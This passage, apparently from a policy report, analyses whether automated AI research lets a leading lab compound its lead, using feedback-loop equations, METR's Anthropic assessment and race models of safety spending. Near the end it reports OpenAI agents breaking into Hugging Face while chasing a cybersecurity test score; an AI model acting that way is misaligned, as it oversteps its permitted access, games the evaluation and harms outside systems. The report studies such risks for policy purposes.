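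Another objection is that copying a model's answers doesn't copy the research system that made the model. The answers don't reveal which experiments failed, how the software keeps thousands of agents from interfering with one another, or how the company divides its chips among projects. That knowledge is closer to the know-how that made one in seven of the products Mansfield studied so expensive to copy. Mansfield also found, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, that Japanese firms innovated faster and more cheaply than American ones when the technology came from outside the firm, but apparently not when it was their own, so a company can be excellent at catching up without being able to lead.

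Open models also seem further behind at research work than their index scores suggest. Epoch's researchers gave six models eleven tasks from their own jobs, such as building data tools and designing studies. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with that. If those results carry over to AI research, a company that relied on an open model would be more than three or four months behind in automation. However, none of the models reliably met Epoch's standards, and even the best fell short at designing informative experiments, the part of research that matters most. The leaders' unreleased models may be better at this, but their public ones did not yet have a lead over open models in it.

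Open models are good at more than tests. In another Epoch experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out from published fixes how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Any company with enough chips can download a model like that and use it for its own research. A trailing developer can therefore start with an open model that is a few months old instead of recreating the leader's automated researcher from scratch. Running tens of thousands of copies of the model would still take a great deal of computing power.

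## Can automated research pull a leader away faster than rivals copy it?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the closed ones, but people still did much of the research at the leading companies. Automation could speed up the leader's research, its rivals' copying, or both. The lead grows if the leader advances through its own research faster than rivals advance by learning from it, and simple algebra shows how fast each has to be.

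### One equation for the feedback

Ord begins with an equation that economists often use for feedback loops:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

*A* is AI efficiency, *dA/dt* is how fast it is improving, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* is the feedback strength, or how much a gain in efficiency speeds up the next gain. If *r* is 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage falls as efficiency rises. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the equation has *A* reaching infinity on a particular date. For an AI whose efficiency is now tripling every year, with *r* at 1.2, that date is about four and a half years away. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite in reality. The equation can still describe progress well for a while, before some limit slows growth.

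Two opposing forces determine *r*. More efficient AI means more AI labour from the same chips, though twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done because they duplicate one another's work. Economists write this effect as λ, which is at most 1. Meanwhile ideas get harder to find, an effect they write as β. If AI does all the research, then

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, *r* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the extra AI labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.76, so growth is about 15% faster. Computing power affects *k* but not *r*, so buying more chips speeds a company up without strengthening the effect of its progress on further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion with a different model.

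Now suppose two companies have the same inputs and learn nothing from each other, and one started six months earlier. The follower retraces the leader's path exactly, so it stays six months behind whatever *r* is. The capability gap behaves differently. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's AI is, if the follower's efficiency is tripling yearly at the start:

| Feedback strength *r* | At the start | Two years later | Three and a half years later |
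|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 25 |

In the bottom row the leader never gains a day on its rival, yet it ends up with an enormous advantage.

### Adding a rival that copies

Ord's equation describes a single developer. The extension below adds a rival that copies that developer. The extension is this report's own illustration, not an estimate from the literature.

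Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the capability gap, so that *x* is 0 when the companies are level and about 0.69 when the leader's AI is twice as efficient. The follower does its own research and also closes the logarithmic gap at a leak rate *s*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g_{\text{leader}} - g_{\text{follower}} - s\,x$$

Each *g* is the yearly logarithmic growth that a company's own research produces. Tripling every year gives a *g* of 1.1. If both companies have the same *k* and *r*, and the gap is small, the leader's better AI makes its own research faster by about (*r* − 1)*gx*. So the gap grows only if

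$$(r-1)\,g > s$$

If the follower's copying closes half of the gap in six months, *s* is 1.39. With *r* at 1.2 and efficiency tripling every year, the left side is 0.22, so copying is about six times as strong as the feedback and the lead shrinks. For the two to balance, *g* would have to be 6.9, which means efficiency growing about a thousandfold every year.

When *r* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and if nothing slowed it down, it would reach that level after 3.8 years. By then, an initial six-month lead would have shrunk to an efficiency advantage of less than 2%. That advantage would start to grow again only in the last months before the equation breaks down.

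The result depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 1.5, sixteenfold yearly growth would be enough for a small lead to grow, and if *r* is 2, fourfold growth would be enough. The result also depends on the equation. Ord shows that progress can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date, for instance if *dA/dt* is proportional to *A* times its logarithm. In that case the feedback widens a small gap at a constant rate, so if copying is stronger than the feedback at first, it stays stronger.

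### When only the leader speeds up

A company doesn't need *r* above 1 to pull ahead. It could automate its research before anyone else and simply run faster. Suppose *r* is 1, the follower's own research still triples its efficiency every year, and the leader's runs twice as fast, with a *g* of 2.2, or ninefold yearly growth. Without copying, the gap would triple every year. If copying still closes half the gap in six months, the lead settles where the two effects balance:

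$$x = \frac{2.2 - 1.1}{1.39} \approx 0.79$$

The leader's AI is then about 2.2 times as efficient as the follower's. Both companies are now improving ninefold a year, and the follower gets half of its growth from its own work and half from the leader's. At that rate, it needs about four months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader's research ran three times as fast, its AI would end up nearly 5 times as efficient as the follower's, but the time lead would still be slightly under six months. At this leak rate, the time lead can't exceed 8.7 months, however fast the leader goes.

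Secrecy changes these numbers a lot:

| Time for copying to close half the gap | Where the gap settles if the leader's research is twice as fast (*r* = 1) | Time lead | Yearly growth needed for a small gap to widen (*r* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 2 months | about a millionfold |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 4 months | about a thousandfold |
| 12 months | 4.9 times | 9 months | 32-fold |
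| 24 months | 24 times | 17 months | 5.7-fold |

A company that could cut its leak rate to a quarter, from the second row of the table to the bottom one, would have the kind of lead that people who expect compounding envision. To widen a small gap, it would need growth within the range of published estimates for AI efficiency. We can't infer the leak rate from the observed lags, because a four-month lag could come from a leader that is much faster than its rivals and leaks a lot, or from one that is only slightly faster and leaks less.

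The least realistic assumption here is that a follower's learning speeds up without limit as it falls further behind. A real company can absorb only so much at once. If a follower's own research tripled its efficiency each year and copying could at most triple it again, the follower could improve at most ninefold a year and would never catch a leader that kept improving faster than that.

The example may also overstate the leader's advantage, because it assumes that the follower never automates its own research. If the follower's research speeds up to match the leader's, the gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.5 within six months and 1.2 within a year.

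Unequal computing power can produce the same difference in speed. If λ is 0.5, a company with four times as many chips improves its methods twice as fast, and the gap again settles at 2.2. If the leader also uses four times as much computing power to train larger models, its combined advantage is almost ninefold, and copying its methods would remove only the 2.2-fold part. A follower with more chips than the leader could overtake it for the same reasons.

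### How strong the feedback is now

To test whether *r* is above 1, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises the productivity of AI research. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Using the speedups that AI engineers report, they estimated that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15%.

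By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, or in Ord's notation, λ is about 0.6 times β. That puts *r* below 1, so a leader with no other advantage would see its capability gap narrow even if nobody copied it. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because they see ample evidence that the return has been rising.

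Much of the uncertainty is about how much progress a given amount of research produces. Economists can estimate this by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, that the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Together these suggest that research effort roughly triples each year. But the estimates they cite for yearly efficiency growth range from threefold to tenfold, which implies that doubling research effort could do anything from roughly doubling efficiency to roughly quadrupling it.

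If AI did all the research and needed only its own labour, the acceleration would sustain itself whenever that number was above one. The low estimate is right at one, and the high estimate is well above it.

Historical evidence gives less reason to expect an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) among researchers who found that past progress in algorithms didn't boost further progress enough to accelerate without additional feedback. But Eth and Davidson also argued that full automation could supply that feedback, because better algorithms would then also increase the research workforce. They define *r* differently, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, but it crosses 1 at the same point.

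### Anthropic's pace roughly doubled

The most direct evidence on a single company is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

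The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of index also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. Todd thinks coding and agent skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

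Newer unreleased models helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. They also make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could reach that conclusion. A rival or regulator that watched only public releases could easily have missed the acceleration.

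In the two-company illustration, a leader running about twice as fast as its follower ends up roughly four months ahead. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors. OpenAI has also automated a lot of its research, and if OpenAI sped up by a similar amount, Anthropic gained no advantage over it by accelerating.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, though it thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

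Outsiders can't check the 80%. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An economist would need those figures to estimate *r*. METR took no payment for the work. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What a doubling says about researchers

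Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses two to three times to allow for doubt about AI's share of the speedup.

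Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, so a two- to threefold improvement requires labour to speed up about four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speedup needed by late 2026 at around tenfold, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

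Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024 (Kwa, 2026). If the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies, under every standard model Kwa tried, that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

Tadepalli disputes AI's share of the credit. METR excluded faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but a company also uses chips to run experiments, and it has good reason to buy more of them when its researchers can test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

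$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computing power}^{0.45}$$

AI's share falls below half after accounting for an increase in research computing power. This matters in a race because a rich follower can buy chips without learning any of the leader's secrets. But if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, some of the chips' effect should count toward AI's share.

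A more basic objection is that Anthropic may have been catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't until late 2025, so both companies may have had the same one-off speedup from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

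If that is right, the doubling is ordinary leapfrogging, in which OpenAI moved ahead with a better method and Anthropic caught up by adopting something similar. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits METR's, since coding agents also became much more useful in late 2025. METR's staff saw internal evidence that persuaded them AI was the main cause, but that evidence can't settle the question for anyone else while it stays secret.

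Even if AI caused the whole doubling, *r* could still be below 1, because a new tool can make research twice as fast once and then add no further speedup. *Recursive Criticality* also points out that progress can become self-sustaining before anyone notices a change of pace. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure whether each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

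### Experiments, chips and money

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Over a longer period, the most likely bottleneck may be computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs; the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product. An AI workforce that generated ideas ten times as fast would still have to test them with the same computing power.

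Limited computing power matters less if clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if research computing power stays the same. Each doubling of AI labour would also produce between 0.55 and 1.15 doublings of efficiency, instead of between one and two, so only the most optimistic estimates would still allow a self-sustaining acceleration.

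Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiments, using differences in the relative cost of researchers and chips at leading AI companies. Cunningham's group, which includes both of them, calls the findings inconclusive. One version of Whitfill and Wu's model implied that labour could replace experiments fairly easily. Another, which allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models, implied that it couldn't. If the second version is right, extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips, and a leader in automation would gain little unless it also led in computing power.

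The bottleneck would also make copied methods less useful to a follower with few chips than to the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that methods for the main stage of training improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

AI may also run out of easy improvements. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, an automated engineer can at most double its speed. If two necessary steps in training each take half of the computing power, making one ten times as efficient reduces the total by only 45%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, and they think this will cause "growth spurts" that end when harder steps limit further progress. A leader could pull away during a spurt and lose its advantage when rivals reach the same limit.

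Revenue from better AI can remove some of these limits by paying for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues add such loops to their model, acceleration still becomes self-sustaining only if total feedback reaches one. If the research loop supplies about 0.6, as their estimate suggests, loops through revenue, chips and data would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody has measured whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop, and note that shortages of electricity or capital could limit computing power.

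This revenue-to-computing loop may be a better source of lock-in than the research loop, because a rival can learn a training method by hiring an engineer who remembers it, but it has to pay for every chip. If the leader's revenue grows faster than its rivals', its share of computing power can keep rising, and so can its advantage in research speed. The gap can last only if rivals also fail to raise money elsewhere.

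### The length of a cycle

An improved AI can't speed up research until developers have trained it, tested it and started using it. Ord shows that the time this takes, called the generation time, limits how explosive progress can be. If each generation takes six months, efficiency can rise by more each time, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord therefore expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once companies can't shorten the generation time any further.

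*Recursive Criticality* gives the limit as a formula. Let *R* be the factor by which a small gain multiplies when it goes around the loop once, after allowing for harder ideas, and let τ be the length of the cycle in years. If *R* is above 1, extra research effort can raise the gain's yearly growth rate towards

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

but not beyond it. With *R* at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small advantage can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year. With a two-month cycle it could grow elevenfold. A leader that shortens its cycle may therefore gain more than one that only adds researchers, and slow training runs or safety tests would hold it back in a way that money can't fully overcome.

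In the same paper's model, leaks between companies can sustain a shared acceleration without preserving anyone's lead. Suppose two identical companies each get 0.7 of the feedback they need from their own work and 0.4 from the other's. Each company's total is 1.1, which is enough to keep both accelerating. But leaks also narrow the gap between them, so the feedback on the gap is 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3, which is too little to stop it from fading.

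## What a race does to spending on safety

Safety tests make each research cycle longer, so a company that skips them can use its improved AI for research sooner. Some safety work doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, since a coding agent that never deletes a customer's files is also a better product. The rest uses resources that could have made the system more capable, and a company with a rival close behind may be tempted to cut that work.

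### Paying for safety with speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

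A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It would then have nearly a 30% chance of success, which it prefers to a rival's victory that is worth nothing to it. So the leader has to cut its safety too, and it is secure only at 0.3, where the follower couldn't win even by dropping every precaution. In general, the leader can afford a safety level of

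$$s_{\text{leader}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead in capability. The chance of disaster in this example is 70%. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could afford a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. The leader spends its whole lead on safety, and the lead buys more when the follower minds losing less.

The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived also give the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. With *µ* at 1, the chance of disaster is:

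| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams can too. The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take extra risks. Adding teams may not increase the danger when skill matters much more than corner-cutting (a high *µ*) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

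These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that each unit of caution always reduces capability by one unit, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the model shows why companies that want to be careful might ask for rules. When two bitter rivals know everything about each other, each team's expected payoff is one sixth. It would be one half if both took every precaution, but neither can safely do so alone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one remedy, in which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits. A team that will get part of the winner's profit has less reason to gamble, just as it would if the teams were less hostile.

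A market with room for a strong second place could have a similar effect. With the 58% and 42% shares from the drug benchmarks, coming second is worth about 72% as much as coming first. If AI companies cared only about sales and the shares were the same, enmity would be 0.28. A capability lead of 0.28 would then be enough for the leader to choose complete safety, compared with a lead of 1 under full enmity. How careful a leader can be therefore depends partly on whether its rivals believe second place is worth having.

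### Desperate followers and nervous leaders

Followers can cause disasters too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when a country competing with a rival would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind isn't very capable, it holds back until it has caught up. If it is more capable and the two sides are very hostile, it may not wait.

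Suppose deployment is worth 10 to the laggard if it goes well and −30 if it ends in disaster. With a 40% risk of disaster, deployment is worth −6 on average, so the laggard holds back. But it deploys if it expects to lose 8 by staying behind.

Making the technology safer can make this race worse. If a new method halves the risk to 20%, deployment is worth 2 on average, so even the laggard that loses nothing by waiting goes ahead, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from zero to 20%. A method that cut the risk to 2% would be far better, but one that only halves it can be worse than no method at all if it persuades cautious actors to deploy.

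*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human participants play a simplified race and found mainly that falling behind led them to develop unsafely. This fits the theory, though the participants risked much less than a company or a country would in a real race.

Knowing more about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models two states that may learn each other's capabilities. In the model, they compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but each cuts safety drastically to win if they discover that they are nearly level. On balance, openness is safer than each side knowing only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually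 more dangerous anyway. The leading AI companies overtook one another within weeks in the autumn of 2026, so full disclosure would probably show them that they are close.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that an actor who overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. AI companies could easily make this mistake because they can't test a rival's internal models.

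### Rushed proteins and rushed reviews

Economists have found something close to this trade-off among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at protein crystals. The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It records objective measures of quality, such as how sharply the data resolve the atoms, so outsiders can check whether a team did careful work.

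In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) estimated how important each protein project's result was likely to be, using information available before the project was finished. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished those projects faster but did poorer work on them. Important proteins might be harder to study well, so Hill and Stein also looked at research groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker in those groups, which suggests that fear of losing the race was part of the cause.

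Researchers can overestimate how much they lose by finishing second. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared teams that had worked on the same structure without knowing who would finish first. The losing team was only 2.5% less likely to publish at all. It was 18% less likely to get into a leading journal, its paper received about a fifth fewer citations, and the effect on its members' careers was modest. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a larger loss. AI companies could also overestimate the harm of losing a race. If a company believes a lead will be permanent, it has the same reason to cut corners on safety whether or not it is right.

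Drugs are closer to AI in what can go wrong than protein measurements are, since a badly measured protein does limited harm and another team can measure it again. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) money from drug companies in return for deadlines on its reviews, at first 12 months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before those deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. They were also more likely to need a prominent new safety warning.

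Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The FDA disputed some of the data, and Carpenter and his co-authors made corrections but stood by their conclusion. The FDA had no competitor, so the study is about time pressure alone. It is still relevant to AI, because safety testers who are given three weeks before a launch also work to a deadline, whatever the company's reasons for setting it.

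### A floor that no competitor can skip

Drug companies race hard, but they still run trials that take years because the law requires it. After a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to show that the drug worked.

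A compulsory test sets a company back much less in the race than a voluntary one. If one drug maker chose to run two years of trials and its rival didn't, the careful company would delay its drug by two years. If both have to run them, a company that started six months ahead is still six months ahead at the end. In Armstrong's model, a law requiring a safety level of at least 0.8 would cut every team's score by the same 0.8. The most capable team would still win, and the risk of disaster couldn't exceed 20%.

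This kind of floor works only if somebody outside the company checks the result, and only against competitors who have to obey it. A pharmaceutical company can't avoid American trials by moving its laboratory to another country, because it needs FDA approval to sell to American patients. A foreign AI developer may be able to do without American customers, particularly if it has a large market at home or intends the system for a government.

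It also matters when the law applies. Drug law stops untested medicines from reaching the public, and a medicine does little for its maker until it is sold, but an unsold AI model can help build its successor. A minimum safety standard that applied only at the point of sale would therefore not cover AI models used for research inside the company, and might give companies a reason to keep their best models internal for longer. The legislation that Anthropic's chief executive outlined in November 2026 would address this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the chief executive's view that a federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence.

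### What a lead can pay for

If leads compound, a little extra speed early on is worth a lot of money. Suppose skipping a safety test raises a company's chance of leading by ten percentage points. By Goettler and Gordon's estimates of what a lead in processors is worth, the shortcut would bring in about $30 billion if firms couldn't learn from each other, but $7.5 billion if they could.

The temptation to spend less on safety is strongest while the companies are nearly level. A leader whose advantage has grown can later be much more careful than any company in a close race, if it chooses to. This is the hopeful version of the compounding argument, and Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a wide American lead. But the leader would have built its automated researchers while the race was close and it was being less careful. Any hidden faults in those researchers could carry over to the systems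 they help build, and extra caution by then might come too late.

If leads erode, winning each round is worth less, and the leader has less time to delay for safety work. A company three months ahead can spend at most three months on testing before its rival catches up, assuming the rival keeps going at the same speed. But a rival that makes much of its progress by copying will slow down when the leader stops producing anything new to copy.

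In the earlier illustration, the leader's own research runs twice as fast as the follower's, and its AI settles at 2.2 times the follower's efficiency, a lead of about four months. If the leader stops all capability research, the follower needs six months to catch up, because copying slows as the gap closes. If better secrecy raised the time copying takes to close half the gap from six months to a year, the leader could stop for a year. These times are upper limits, because the follower might also copy from a third company or work harder once it sees a chance to take the lead.

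The pause also reduces the leader's long-run advantage less than it first appears to. After a three-month pause, the leader's AI is only 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. Once the leader restarts, its advantage climbs back to about 1.8 within six months and 2.0 within a year. Without the pause it would have stayed at 2.2, because the leader's other discoveries would have leaked to the follower. Since the leader can't save an eroding lead for a more dangerous moment, it might as well give up some of it by pausing now.

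If leads compound, the same three-month delay has a permanent effect. A leader whose efficiency was growing ninefold a year would be behind where it could have been by a factor of 1.7, and with feedback strength above 1 the shortfall would keep growing. A leader that is far ahead may still keep its lead, but a company that is only slightly ahead probably wouldn't, and that company is the most likely to face the decision about whether to delay.

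If rivals catch up within months, a leader's caution protects the world for only those months. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave defenders against cyberattacks a head start of only about five months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes were near the frontier, but the attitudes of the people running them matter more when rivals can catch up quickly.

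### Rules, shared methods and secrets

A common rule helps in both cases, but it has to work differently in each. If leads compound, a company that cheats can gain a permanent advantage, so inspectors have to catch it quickly. If a new generation takes two months, a company that cheats unnoticed for six months can advance three generations. In this case the rule needs to cover only the few companies that could win, but it requires inspectors inside them.

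If leads erode, a company that breaks a safety rule loses its advantage over time, so slower inspection does less harm. But the rule has to cover many more companies, because followers will match the leaders' current abilities within a year. It may also have to cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

Sharing safety methods makes the most sense if leads erode, because the leader's competitors will soon have dangerous systems whatever it does, and it would rather they knew how to control them. Sharing a method that slows its users down hardly hurts the leader, but it may also do little good, since followers can ignore it. Followers will readily adopt a method that makes models both safer and more useful, but it will also help them catch up. If leads compound, sharing seems less urgent, because followers may never build the systems that need the method. In either case,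 the example of the 20% risk is a reason not to share methods that work only half the time.

A leader could also bargain with a laggard. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard agrees to give up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology while checking that they don't build bombs. When being ahead is very valuable, the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is almost level would rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has little need to share its discoveries. If AI leads compound, the gap will eventually grow too wide for such a bargain.

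Secrecy gives the leader more time for safety work by lengthening its lead, as the increase from six months to a year in the illustration suggests. Some of the spending on secrecy also improves safety directly. After its agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was securing its research environments, and measures that contain a model can also help to prevent its theft.

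But secrecy makes rules hard to enforce, and *Triple Risk* adds that it leaves the public with less to debate. It could also mean that each company learns only from its own accidents. However, a company can keep its training methods secret, since they help rivals catch up, and still publish its incidents, test results and safety techniques. It is harder to decide what to do with information that would both help rivals and improve safety, such as how fast the company's models are improving.

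### The limits proposed in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, the companies tested how long they could delay development without falling too far behind. In July, OpenAI agents trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described the breach as the first he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By August 18, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In late September, it paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

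OpenAI says the September pause significantly hurt its competitive position. Four weeks later, its GPT-6 Astra was still tied for first place on Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI had presumably trained that model before the pause, so any damage would show up in later models.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, which is almost exactly the reasoning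 of Armstrong's model.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those details would still have to be negotiated. If leads compound, the lack of an inspector is the most serious gap, because by the time anyone noticed that a company had secretly passed a limit, its rivals might be unable to catch up.

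OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which is how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 and published the company's own record. He admitted that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. The reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that disclosure is risky, because companies that learn they are nearly level may cut safety to get ahead. But companies can't agree on a limit without a common measure. Disclosure is therefore much safer if it comes with a binding limit than if it comes first and no limit follows.

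Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as coding.

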